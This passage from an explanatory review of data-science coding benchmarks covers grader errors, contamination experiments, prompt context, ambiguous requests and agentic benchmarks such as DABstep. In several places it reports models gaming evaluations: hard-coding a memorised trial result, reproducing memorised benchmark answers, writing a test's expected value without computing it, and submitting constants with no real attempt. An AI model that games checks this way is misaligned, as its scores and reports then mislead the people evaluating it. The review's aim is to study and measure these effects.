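Experts can disagree about the right answer even when they have the data. Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to write their own queries for the 30 columns with wrong reference values. Pairs of engineers got the same result for 57.8% of the columns on average, and all three got different results for six columns. The researchers therefore deleted the columns instead of replacing the values.

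They kept the 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions and still counted the agent's answers as failures, arguing that agents should be able to handle uncertainty. But a grader that accepts only one reading of "the 2010 season" doesn't measure this ability well. An analyst would ask which season was meant or state her assumption, and would get no credit for doing so if she chose the other season. The experts who revised BixBench rewrote the unclear questions instead, so scores on two "verified" benchmarks can mean different things.

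### Accepted answers get less scrutiny

Auditors usually start with failures, because failures make a benchmark look unfair. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and other software, acknowledges that such a sample can't be used to estimate how often graders accept wrong answers. The same is true of the ARCADE and ExeDS samples. In ELT-Bench-Verified, the blind reviewers checked 15 of the 1,572 columns that both graders had accepted and found no mistakes, but the error rate could still be as high as 18%.

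Correcting false rejects alone can only raise a score. The two studies here that could also detect false accepts found the scores were too high. Ye's scores fell by up to 5.7 points under the official grading, and DS-1000's would fall by about half a point if the graders made no mistakes. False accepts may be harder to find in stronger models' answers, because the remaining wrong answers are more likely to be plausible.

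## Experiments that test for memorised answers and shortcuts

A model may answer correctly because it worked out the problem, or because its training data contained the problem and its solution, which researchers call contamination. Running the code can't distinguish these cases, even with a faultless grader, because a recalled program gives the same output as one written from scratch.

The effect on a score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose that it has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the problems and would solve a share *s* of the rest by ordinary means. Then

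$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)s$$

If *m* is 0.2, memorisation raises the score of a model with *s* = 0.4 from 40% to 52%, but it raises the score of a model with *s* = 0.9 only from 90% to 92%.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers usually test for contamination indirectly. They change the problems or remove something, then measure how far the score falls. But each change also affects something other than memory.

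### Rewording the problem or changing its answer

While building DS-1000, Lai and colleagues ran an experiment on numpy-100, a set of 100 short NumPy exercises with solutions. GitHub users have copied the set more than 4,700 times, so any model trained on GitHub was probably trained on many copies of it. The team had Codex-002 write ten answers to each of 20 exercises, graded every answer with one test case, and then repeated the test with altered exercises.

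One exercise is to find the index of the 100th element in a 6 × 7 × 8 array. The published solution is `np.unravel_index(99, (6,7,8))`, with 99 instead of 100 because Python counts from zero. Some variants keep this answer but change the wording ("I need to find the index of the 100th element") or require the model to complete a function. Another variant changes the 100th element to the 99th, so the correct code contains 98 instead.

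| Version of the exercises | Codex-002, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% |
| New wording or code format, same answer | 50.8% |
| Different answer | 23.6% |

Codex-002 still gave the old answer in 36% of the cases where the right answer had changed. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than the drop in its score, because a model that was merely weak at NumPy would make varied mistakes and would be unlikely to keep repeating the published solution to a slightly different exercise. The old answers could account for up to 36 of the 49 points that Codex-002 lost.

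Some of these errors may not come from memorisation. A programmer who forgot that Python counts from zero would also write 99 when asked for the 99th element, so that exercise can't distinguish an ordinary slip from a memorised answer. With only 20 exercises, each score has a standard error of up to about 11 points. The fall to 23.6% is much too large to be chance, but the fall to 50.8% is less certain. Lai and colleagues also state that the changes make the exercises no harder for people, but they judged this rather than measured it.

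They made the same comparison on DS-1000, where the drops were much smaller:

| Change to the problem | pandas | NumPy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solution, different wording or example | 37.3% → 31.9% | 61.2% → 58.4% | 53.2% → 49.8% |
| Different solution, same intended difficulty | 36.8% → 33.2% | 56.7% → 49.0% | 47.2% → 38.2% |
| Deliberately harder | 39.9% → 17.7% | 52.7% → 27.1% | 46.8% → 21.0% |

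About half of the overall 9.0-point drop in the second row comes from three machine-learning libraries that supply only 32 of the 191 variants, so the overall figure is a poor guide to pandas. The pandas score fell by 3.6 points over 88 variants, or about three problems. The 5.4-point fall after rewording is little more than one problem out of 24. Either fall could easily be due to chance.

Even a real drop of this size would be hard to interpret. Codex-002's score fell by more than 20 points in both libraries on the deliberately harder variants in the last row. If some of the variants in the second row were accidentally a little harder than their originals, that alone could lower the score by a few points.

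Lai and colleagues suggest that Codex-002 had memorised some Stack Overflow solutions, but fewer than it had from numpy-100, because websites have copied them less often. This is plausible, but even the "original" DS-1000 problems are edited versions of the posts. If those edits were enough to disrupt a memorised answer, the comparison would not detect the memorisation.

### Renaming pandas and NumPy

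A more drastic change is to give every function a new name. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, did this by hand to PandasEval and NumpyEval, two benchmarks their team had published with CERT. In MonkeyEval, the altered PandasEval, pandas becomes `monkey`, a DataFrame becomes a `knowledgeframe`, and the method `isin`, which checks whether values are in a list, becomes `iscontain`. The altered NumpyEval is called BeatNumEval.

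These are the scores of CodeGen, an open model, in its version with 350 million parameters:

| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| PandasEval | 14.24% | 46.04% |
| MonkeyEval | 0.95% | 8.89% |
| NumpyEval | 19.31% | 60.58% |
| BeatNumEval | 5.15% | 18.79% |

Codex, with 12 billion parameters, fell from 18.88% on PandasEval to 1.47% on MonkeyEval, which renames pandas functions. Renaming also stops a model from using what it has legitimately learned about pandas, such as which function removes duplicate rows, so the drop does not show that over 90% of these models' correct answers on PandasEval came from memory of the problems. An experienced analyst who wasn't given the new names would also fail most of MonkeyEval. Zan and colleagues used unfamiliar names deliberately, because they wanted to test how well models write code for a company's private library rather than detect contamination.

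The difference between the two libraries fits this explanation. CodeGen kept about a quarter of its pass@1 score on BeatNumEval but only a fifteenth on MonkeyEval. Much NumPy code consists of arithmetic and indexing, such as `a[:, None]+b*2`, which contains no function names, so the renaming doesn't change it.

Telling the model the new names can separate the two effects. Zan and colleagues gave it the name, inputs and a one-sentence description of each function in the reference solution. CodeGen's score on MonkeyEval rose only from 0.95% to 2.14%, and Codex's from 1.47% to 3.58%. If the names had been the only obstacle, the scores should have recovered much further.

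But memorised answers aren't the only possible explanation. One sentence doesn't explain what a function's options do or how it combines with others, and a model has learned such things about pandas from thousands of programs. CodeGen was also bad at using this kind of help. Its score on PandasEval fell from 14.24% to 11.21% when it received the same information about the real functions.

Memorisation, which renaming could have prevented, later became a problem for the renamed benchmarks themselves. In *EVOR*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested two newer models, CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) and a late-2023 version of ChatGPT, on these benchmarks without giving them any documentation. They also made two new benchmarks from DS-1000 problems by altering SciPy and TensorFlow. They renamed functions, merged some of them and added new types of object.

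| Benchmark | CodeLlama | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MonkeyEval | 80.2% | 38.6% |
| BeatNumEval | 70.3% | 27.7% |
| Altered SciPy (new) | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Altered TensorFlow (new) | 17.8% | 11.1% |

MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval had been on GitHub since 2022, well before CodeLlama's release, and Su and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama trained on them. The new benchmarks are harder, so CodeLlama's low scores on them aren't enough to show that it memorised the old ones. The comparison with ChatGPT is stronger evidence, because the two models did about equally well on the new benchmarks, but CodeLlama scored more than twice as high as ChatGPT on both of the old renamed sets. If CodeLlama would otherwise have matched ChatGPT's 38.6% on MonkeyEval, the formula above implies that it had memorised about two thirds of the problems.

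Even ChatGPT's score looks high, because a model without documentation can only guess that `isin` is now `iscontain`. Unless a problem needs no renamed function, a right answer therefore suggests that the benchmark was in the model's training data. However, scores could also be high because the grading accepted the old pandas names, and only a search of the training data would show whether it included the benchmark.

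### Old notebooks and newly written ones

ARCADE takes a different approach by comparing problems from public notebooks with problems that freelancers wrote from scratch about recent datasets. Yin and colleagues found a large gap in every model they tested. These figures are from the 2022 preprint:

| Model | Existing notebooks, pass@30 | New notebooks, pass@30 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 67.8% | 26.0% | 41.8 |
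| PaLM 62B, further trained on Python files | 74.7% | 39.8% | 34.9 |
| PaChiNCo (also trained on notebooks) | 78.3% | 48.6% | 29.7 |
| CodeGen 16B | 64.0% | 26.3% | 37.7 |
| InCoder 6B | 57.2% | 15.8% | 41.4 |

The new problems are harder, but Yin and colleagues also suspect that some of the old notebooks, or similar ones, were in the training data. They had tried to prevent this before the last stage of PaChiNCo's training by removing about 350,000 notebooks that had at least one cell resembling a cell in the benchmark's old notebooks. But PaLM had already trained on general web pages and Python files, which may have included copies of several benchmark notebooks that are popular tutorials.

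The gap narrowed from 41.8 points in PaLM to 29.7 in PaChiNCo. If the notebook stage of training had mainly taught the model answers to the existing problems, the gap should have widened. The evidence is weak, because a model that already solves 75% of the existing problems has less room to improve on them. It also doesn't show what PaLM had learned before that stage.

Difficulty explains part of the gap, since the new problems need more library calls. To allow for this, Yin and colleagues compared problems with similar numbers of calls, and PaChiNCo still generally did better on the existing ones. They conclude that the new problems are also harder in other ways. But the model would also do better on the existing problems if it had memorised some of them, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

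Counting calls would also miss the effect of writing the request before the code, which the freelancers did only for the new notebooks. A fairer comparison would use notebooks that strangers posted online after the model's training ended and have the same freelancers describe them in the same way, so that the two sets differed mainly in age.

The new half of ARCADE dates from 2022, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen it, just as CodeLlama could have seen MonkeyEval. A high score from a current model on both halves would not rule out contamination. The same applies to DS-1000's altered problems, which protected the benchmark against memorised Stack Overflow answers but have been public for years.

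### Asking about a file without providing it

The experiments on wording, names and new notebooks date from 2022, with follow-up tests in 2024. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment in *DSGym*, a system for testing and training data-analysis agents. They gave leading models questions about data files but withheld the files. A model that relies on the data should then do no better than guessing.

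The experiment removed the data files from three benchmarks. QRData has questions on statistics and cause and effect, DAEval has short questions about data files, and DiscoveryBench tests whether an agent can make scientific findings from data. Without the files, performance fell on average by 40.5% on QRData, 86.8% on DAEval and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench. These drops are apparently relative to the score with the files. If so, a model that scored 60% on QRData with the files would score about 36% without them.

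Two QRData questions show how a model can answer correctly without having memorised the benchmark. In one, the model correctly classified a variable called `smoke` as categorical rather than numerical from its name alone.

The other question is which group in a study of acupuncture for migraine had more patients free of pain after 24 hours. The model searched for the file, failed to find it, and recognised the study as a textbook example. It then wrote the figures into its program from memory, with 10 of 43 treated patients and 2 of 46 control patients free of pain. The program calculated 23.26% and 4.35%, and the model answered correctly.

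Running code doesn't show that an agent used the data. Most of the pandas benchmarks have the same weakness in principle. For example, ExeDS compares printed output with a stored result, so it would accept a program that prints the correct number from memory. A grader that also ran the code on a changed copy of the file would reject that program.

Together AI, where several of the researchers work, says in its announcement that the models rely on information memorised in training. The paper is more cautious and also mentions general knowledge and pattern matching. This fits the evidence better, because the experiment shows that models could answer a question without its file, but not how they did so. Guessing can also produce correct answers, since some QRData questions have only two or three possible answers. DAEval questions often require exact figures, sometimes to four decimal places,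 which is probably one reason its scores fell so much further.

Nie and colleagues used the same method to clean QRData and DAEval. They ran five models on each question without the data file and removed the question if at least three answered correctly. They had already checked every question by hand and removed faulty ones, such as one whose options A and B were identical and another whose stored answer lacked the p-value that the question asked for.

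The three-out-of-five rule will remove some questions by luck. If five models guess independently among three options, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \binom{5}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{51}{243} \approx 21\%$$

With two options, the chance is 50%. However, the rule keeps a question if only one or two of the five models have memorised it, so it would probably have missed CodeLlama's apparent exposure to MonkeyEval if the other four models had not been trained on it.

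The cleaned sets contain 251 questions from QRData and 181 from DAEval. (The paper's count of 972 analysis tasks and the percentages it reports imply these totals.) Current models can still answer many of them with the files:

| Model | Cleaned QRData | Cleaned DAEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 60.2% | 89.5% |
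| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 92.3% |

The results suggest that shortcuts are not the main reason for high DAEval scores. After the team removed the questions that most models could answer without a file, the four models still answered about nine in ten of the remaining questions correctly. Their scores are too close for the benchmark to rank them, although GPT-4o, from 2024, scored highest.

Nie and colleagues also compared scores before and after this filter on a version of QRData without the faulty questions. Every model did worse after filtering, by up to about 21% of its earlier score, and smaller open models lost the most. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these models had relied on shortcuts.

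The drop could occur without any shortcuts. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions are easy enough to answer without the data. A model that reads the file every time might get 38 of these right, along with 30 of the other 60, for a score of 68%. Removing the easy questions lowers its score to 50%, a relative drop of 26%. A smaller model that can solve few of the hard questions would lose even more. To find out whether a model uses the data when it has the file, researchers could change the values and see whether its answer changes too.

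The filter also makes the benchmark less like real work, because it removes questions with predictable answers, such as whether a treatment worked in a well-known trial. Analysts still have to check the data in practice, even though the data often confirm what they expected. A benchmark made up mostly of surprising answers is a better test of whether a model reads the file, but it gives a worse estimate of how often the model would be right in ordinary use.

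### Using fresh problems as a control

Difficulty is a rival explanation for the drops after rewording, and a control group could help to rule it out. Researchers could write fresh problems that no model has seen, make the same kinds of change to them, and compare the drops:

$$\text{effect of exposure} \approx (A_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{old}}) - (A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

Here *A* is the score on the original wording and *B* is the score after the change. If a model fell from 80% to 60% on old problems and from 70% to 55% on fresh ones, the change itself would explain about 15 points of the 20-point drop on old problems. Exposure to those problems might explain the other 5. The numpy-100 experiment had no such control, although its count of old answers partly makes up for that.

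The best agent on the public DS-1000 leaderboard solves 87.3% of the test problems. By the formula at the start of this section, if its models had memorised the answers to 30% of the problems, the agent would still have had to solve about 82% of the rest. If they had memorised half, it would have had to solve about 75% of the rest. These estimates assume that the memorised problems are no easier than the others. The true share is unknown, but memorisation could explain most of the score only if the models had memorised a very large part of the benchmark, as CodeLlama seems to have done with MonkeyEval.

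## Experiments that change what the model is told

Besides the request, a model's prompt may contain the tests that will grade the answer, a description of the table, or correct code for the earlier steps. Several teams have varied this information while keeping the tasks the same, and this can change the score by more than the gap between competing models.

### Showing the model its tests

In DSP, the cell after the gap contains the instructor's tests. Chandel and colleagues compared versions of JuPyT5 that could and couldn't see this cell:

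| What JuPyT5 saw | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier cell | 6.5% | 25.3% |
| One earlier cell and the tests | 22.3% | 67.9% |
| Three earlier cells | 11.2% | 37.9% |
| Three earlier cells and the tests | 33.4% | 77.5% |

With three earlier cells, a single attempt with the tests succeeded almost as often as the best of 100 attempts without them.

Chandel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the tests show the model what its code must do. Suppose an assignment is to fill the missing hours in `df`, the small table of video games, with a typical value, and a test requires the result to be 17.0. The mean of the other values is 17 and the median is 16, so the test shows that the instructor wants the mean. A model could even write 17.0 into the table without calculating anything.

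The other explanation is that JuPyT5 often added its own assert statements when the prompt didn't include the instructor's, and some of them were wrong, so a correct solution could fail because of an unnecessary assert after it. Chandel and colleagues suggested ignoring these lines but left that for later work, so it is unknown how much of the 22-point gain this explains. The two versions of the model were also trained differently. The one given the tests was trained on notebooks with the following cell included, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding tests to a fixed model's prompt.

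Whether the higher scores are realistic depends on the user. Chandel and colleagues have in mind people who practise test-driven development, writing tests before code. Yin and colleagues object that writing tests burdens users who don't normally do it. The objection is strongest for tests that contain the answer, because an analyst who already knew that the average was 17.0 would have little reason to ask for it. She could still write weaker tests, for example that no values are missing or that the result has one row per region, but these help a model much less.

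Chandel and colleagues also tried choosing a sample without tests, by picking the one to which JuPyT5 gave the highest average probability, but this was only modestly better than taking a single sample. For an analyst who writes no tests, 11.2% is therefore a better estimate of JuPyT5's success rate than 33.4%, though the faulty assertions may make it slightly too low.

### Column descriptions and earlier cells

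ARCADE's prompts list the columns of each loaded table with an example value for each, such as `Engineering (90)`, but contain no tests. When Yin and colleagues removed these lists, PaChiNCo's pass@30 fell from 48.6% to 37.2% on the new problems, but only from 78.3% to 75.5% on the problems from existing notebooks.

PaChiNCo lost nearly a quarter of its score on the new problems and less than 4% on the existing ones. The existing problems are easier, and their code may reveal more of the column names. A model that had memorised a popular notebook would also be able to produce its column names without being given them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

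The lists cover only the tables that a notebook loads, not the ones its code creates. Most of PaChiNCo's crashes on the new problems came from referring to columns or other parts of a table that didn't exist. More than half of these involved operations such as `groupby`, which can produce a table with a new structure. An analyst would normally display the new table to see its structure, but PaChiNCo had to infer it from the code.

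Yin and colleagues also varied the number of earlier cells in the prompt. The cell just before the gap contains the request, so a prompt with one cell has only the request and the column lists.

| Cells in the prompt | Existing notebooks, pass@30 | New notebooks, pass@30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 17% |
| 3 | 72% | 36% |

The gains levelled off after five to seven cells. With only one cell, most errors occurred because the model failed to refer to variables the solution needed. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of pandas skill, since no programmer could know that an unseen earlier cell had named a column `max`.

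Earlier cells also show the model how to solve similar problems. JuPyT5 sometimes copied the structure of an earlier solution and adapted its comments to the new task. Examples from outside the notebook can help in the same way. When Yin and colleagues added four examples with step-by-step solutions, PaChiNCo's pass rate rose by 6 points on the first two problems in a notebook, which have the least earlier code to learn from.

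### Correct answers to earlier tasks

Because DSP and ARCADE both supply correct answers to the earlier problems, their scores don't show how mistakes build up over a notebook.

Suppose that a notebook has *n* linked steps, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that it notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole notebook is right is

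$$P(\text{all right}) = \bigl(p + (1-p)r\bigr)^n$$

For nine steps with *p* = 0.9, this gives the 39% calculated earlier if the model repairs none of its mistakes. The figure rises to 63% if it repairs half of them and to 83% if it repairs 80%.

The 39% figure is too low if mistakes are concentrated in difficult notebooks. For example, a model that is always right in half of the notebooks and right 80% of the time in the rest averages 90% per step but completes 57% of notebooks without a mistake. Many problems are also only loosely linked. In the two DSEval benchmarks with linked problems, the average chain of dependent problems is about four long, and a chain of four succeeds 66% of the time when *p* = 0.9.

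Zhang and colleagues tested how well models from 2023 could repair their own code when shown its output and error messages. Of the programs that crashed, 15% still crashed after the fourth attempt, 41% stopped crashing but failed in some other way, and the remaining 44% or so were fixed. Some of the changes that only stopped the crash may have left the user worse off, with a wrong result and no warning instead of an obvious error. The models also stopped revising as soon as the benchmark judged their answer correct, whereas an agent working for an analyst has to decide for itself when to stop.

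The harm from earlier mistakes also depends on what the model knows about the current state of the data. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 different kinds of context on DSEval's Kaggle problems, with and without correcting its earlier mistakes:

| Supplied with the request | Earlier mistakes corrected | Earlier mistakes left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Earlier code | 53.8% | 40.4% |
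| Descriptions of the current variables | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| Both, with the descriptions first | 59.8% | 56.8% |
| Both, with the code first | 61.4% | 52.5% |

Showing the model the earlier code helped about as much as showing it descriptions of the variables when the earlier steps were correct. When mistakes remained in those steps, the model's score fell 13 points with only the code and less than one point with only the descriptions. A likely reason is that a description shows what a table contains after a mistake, while the code shows only what the model tried to do. A benchmark that always supplies correct earlier code can't measure this difference.

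*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets mistakes accumulate over much longer sessions. It turns Kaggle notebooks into 68 tasks averaging 33 requests each. The agent keeps its own variables and results throughout, and a language model compares each answer with a reference. Some requests go back to an earlier stage of the analysis. In a study of markets for Netflix, for instance, request 24 uses the scores as they stood at request 12, before a penalty was applied.

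Five models from early 2026 averaged between 32% and 48%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first tenth of a session and the last. On ARCADE, by contrast, PaChiNCo did better on problems that came later in a notebook. More context seems to help when the earlier answers in it are correct, and to help much less when they may be wrong.

The fall occurs partly because later requests in LongDS-Bench tend to be more complicated. But when Xu and colleagues had failures classified by cause, between 52% and 69% of them, depending on the model, involved losing track of earlier work or building on an earlier mistake. In the largest group of failures, the answer would have been right if the earlier results had been correct.

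A model can have a low average over a long session even if it is highly accurate on single steps. One that gets each new request right 95% of the time but never recovers from a mistake would average only 47% over 33 linked requests. In this extreme case, accuracy would fall by about 71 points between the first and last tenths of the session, considerably more than Xu and colleagues observed.

They also deleted the agent's variables partway through a session, so that it had to rebuild them from the conversation. This helped slightly in sessions with low or medium accuracy and did serious harm in those with high accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can clear away mistakes but also destroys useful work. This is plausible, but chance would produce a similar pattern, because they grouped the sessions by their accuracy without a reset, and a session that went unusually badly once will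 tend to go better on a second attempt. Rerunning the sessions without a reset would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

### Requests with more than one reading

In a small sample of ARCADE's requests, Yin and colleagues found that about 45% were underspecified, and that earlier requests or code clarified about 30% of these. For example, a request that begins "How many of them" depends on the one before it. For the rest of the underspecified requests, about three in ten of the sample, even a careful reader of the notebook couldn't be sure of the expected output.

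The case for keeping such short, vague requests in a benchmark is that people write them, so an assistant has to cope with them. A test without them would make the assistant look more dependable than it is.

The case for removing them is that a fixed reference answer matches only one reading, as with "the 2010 season". *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the ratings of low-budget horror films are related to their budgets. The question doesn't define "low-budget", so an assistant that chose a sensible limit and calculated correctly could still get a different number from the reference. If a request has two equally likely readings, even a perfect programmer who must pick one will be marked wrong half the time.

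The strength of each case depends on what is unclear. If the only question is whether to return a list or a Series, a tolerant grader can accept both, but it cannot help with "low-budget", because different budget limits give different answers.

Dutta and colleagues keep the vague requests but add a simulated user, a language model that can read the reference code. If the assistant asks what "low-budget" means, the simulated user checks the code and replies that the limit is $1,000,000. It is meant to give such details only when asked.

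This makes grading fairer, but the original analysis may have used a different limit or cleaned the data differently. The 1,420 problems come from published articles and notebooks, which often don't include the code for the results they report, so a language model wrote code for each problem and revised it until the output supported the published answer. In the film example, it tried different limits until the correlation came out at -0.1259.

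On ConDABench, newer models tended to be more accurate and ask fewer questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest and had fairly short conversations, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had longer ones and scored lower. These results don't show whether the models asked when they needed to. Finding that out would require testing them on clear and unclear versions of the same task.

### Ambig-DS

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) made such pairs from existing benchmarks. Its tasks involve building predictive models, unlike ARCADE's wrangling and queries. Five agents attempted each task in its original form, in an unclear form, and in the unclear form with permission to ask one question. The grading was the same in all three conditions.

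**Hiding what to predict.** In 51 tasks, the researchers hid which column the agent should predict. One original task is to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour, in a column called `count`. To make it unclear, the researchers renamed this column `val_1`, added a decoy column called `val_2`, and asked the agent only to predict the "value". In other tasks, `val_2` is the right column.

The false column contains the same values as the real one in a different order. The researchers arranged the values to follow other columns in the table and added noise, so that both columns would be about equally easy to predict. Simple statistical checks and language models couldn't reliably identify the real column.

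**Hiding how predictions are scored.** In the other 61 tasks, the data stayed the same but the description no longer named the scoring measure. One task is to say whether aerial photographs contain a cactus. Without the measure, it is unclear whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

These are the results for the tasks with a hidden column, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Agent's model | Clear task | Unclear task | Unclear, one question allowed | Wrong column predicted in unclear task |
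|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |

The 39% to 63% in the last column is close to what a coin toss would give, and an agent couldn't be expected to do much better. Stoisser and colleagues criticize the agents for not telling the user that there was a choice, rather than for choosing wrongly.

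Some agents detected the problem. Gemini 3 Flash stated it in its working in 64% of the runs examined, but its final answer never invited the user to correct the choice. GPT-5.4 invited a correction in 4% of runs, and the other models never did. "Silent" is a slightly harsh word for this, because in at least half of their final answers, four of the five models named the column they had used. A careful user could have caught the mistake, but only if she knew there was something to check.

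In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as rentals by casual and registered users, which are separate columns in the original file, and predicted their sum. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, and returned to 0.937 when it could request clarification.

Hiding the scoring measure lowered scores by less, between 0.04 and 0.09 points, but scores on the clear tasks were already low, at 0.11 to 0.31. Agents optimised for a different measure in 5% to 18% of runs. In one task, predicting which requests for free pizza succeeded, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted zeros and ones where the grader needed probabilities, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340.

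In another 8% to 49% of runs, the agent made no real attempt and submitted something like a constant or a copied baseline. Stoisser and colleagues count these runs as silent failures under ambiguity. For two models, the missing measure was probably not the main cause, because letting the agent ask questions left the rate at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowered it only from 49% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

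Letting the model ask one question recovered between 60% and 89% of the points lost to a hidden column. The remaining loss may have a separate cause, because the unclear versions also replace the names of the other columns, such as temperature and humidity, with codes such as `f_01`. An answer about the target doesn't restore those names. Their absence probably had a small effect, because runs that predicted the right column in the unclear tasks still averaged 0.70 to 0.85.

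The agents were much worse at judging when a question was necessary. Stoisser and colleagues compared two instructions, one that simply allowed a question and one that discouraged unnecessary questions. These are the ranges across the five models:

| Instruction | What was hidden | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| May ask one question | Column to predict | 94–100% | 51–100% |
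| Ask only if necessary | Column to predict | 33–96% | 0–8% |
| May ask one question | Scoring measure | 79–100% | 33–100% |
| Ask only if necessary | Scoring measure | 0–70% | 0–5% |

With the permissive instruction, most models asked about nearly everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about matters of style in 88% of the clear column tasks. With the stricter instruction, GPT-5.4 never asked about a hidden scoring measure. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask, but this is less true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the stricter instruction, it asked in 94% of the tasks with a hidden column, 70% of those with a hidden scoring measure, and none of the clear ones.

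In this experiment, another language model answered the agent's question immediately and had the correct information. The gains from asking therefore show how much a good answer helps an agent that has one chance to ask for it. A real user may answer late, vaguely or wrongly. The experiment also doesn't show how often agents misread ordinary requests, because real tables rarely have two candidate columns with meaningless names.

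## Tests of whole analyses by agents

An agent asked which fees a shop owes may start with a folder of files instead of a loaded table and a list of its columns. It then has to find the relevant files, read the documentation, write code, look at the result, and revise the code until it decides it has finished. ARCADE and DS-1000 test one step in the middle of this process. Several newer benchmarks test the whole process and mostly grade the final output, which may be a number, a file or a report.

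In such a task, an agent's code can all work as intended and still produce a wrong answer, because the agent never opened one of the files or didn't apply a rule it had read several steps earlier.

### One DABstep question from start to finish

The 450 questions in *DABstep* come from anonymised internal queries at Adyen, a payments company. An agent gets seven files, including a table of over 138,000 card payments, a list of more than 1,000 fee rules, a description of the merchants, and a manual that explains how the fees work.

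One question asks which fee rules applied to a shop called Belles_cookbook_store on the tenth day of 2023. The answer must be a list of rule numbers separated by commas. This is how an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet went about it:

1. It listed the files and read the manual.
2. It looked up the shop in the merchant file. The first attempt crashed because the code treated a list as a dictionary, but the second found the shop's category and account type.
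3. It printed one fee rule to see what fields a rule has.
4. It looked for a `date` column in the payments table, found that there wasn't one, and read the table's documentation.
5. It selected the shop's 37 payments from that day, which had 17 different combinations of card scheme, credit status and authorisation code.
6. It compared these combinations with every fee rule and submitted the 32 rules that matched.

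The answer was wrong. Some rules apply only to shops with a certain fraud rate or volume of payments in that month, as the agent could have known from the manual. It never calculated these figures, so its list contained rules that didn't apply. (Its code also ignored two other fields, the delay before a payment is final and whether the payment stayed within one country, although the paper blames only the monthly figures.)

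A user would see a list of 32 numbers in the right format. The scoring program rejects any list that has a different number of items from the reference list, so the agent got no credit for the correct rules it included.

The DABstep paper acknowledges that many useful analyses end in a report, but the benchmark uses only tasks with short answers, to avoid the cost and possible bias of having people or a language model grade reports. This narrows the range of tasks but lets anyone with the answer key reproduce the grades. In a test on 75 answers, the scoring program agreed with two human annotators' final verdicts every time. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 4%, and the test didn't check the reference answers themselves, some of which Ye's audit put in doubt.

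(The paper gives the tolerance for numbers as 0.0001 in one place and 0.01 in another. The second figure would let the wrong answer in Ye's example pass.)

The benchmark has 72 easy questions and 378 hard ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on the hard questions, 14.6%, and answered 76.4% of the easy ones. The designers made the hard questions from only 23 core questions by changing details such as the month or the merchant. By the earlier formula for related problems, a score of 47% on the hard questions has a standard error of 2.6 points if the variants are unrelated, 7.6 points if results within a core question have a correlation of 0.5, and 10.4 points if all variants of a question succeed or fail together. A ten-point gap between two agents may therefore come from just two or three core questions.

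### Four ways to build a longer task

KramaBench requires an agent to find its sources in a data lake, a large collection of mixed files. Its 104 tasks cover six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfires. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) lists KramaBench's grading method as a language-model judge.

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a computer desktop. The agent sees screenshots and works with a mouse and keyboard, opening a notebook or code editor. In *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the agent works through code and commands, but with much larger files.

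| | DABstep | KramaBench | DSAgentBench | AgenticDataBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 450 | 104 | 275 | 344 |
| Source | Queries at a payments company | Published studies | Four annotators, using public datasets | 102 from a financial technology company, 242 drafted by a model and revised by experts |
| Length | At least six steps in the paper's hard example | 34 lines of reference code | Four to five analytical steps | 114 lines of reference code |
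| Data | 138,000 payments and six other files | 16 MB per task | Mostly tables from public sites | 493 MB per task |
| Grading | Program checks a short answer | Language-model judge | Program checks the files produced, with a model judging some charts | Programs compare tables, charts, text or predictions |

The amount of data per task in AgenticDataBench varies widely by subject area. Tasks average less than 100 MB in nine of the 15 areas, but 3.3 GB in marketing. File size affects how an agent should work. Some agents wrote a separate program for each step and reloaded a file of about 1 GB each time, so they often ran out of time. Smolagents, an agent program that keeps data in memory between steps as a notebook does, had the best scores on the marketing tasks.

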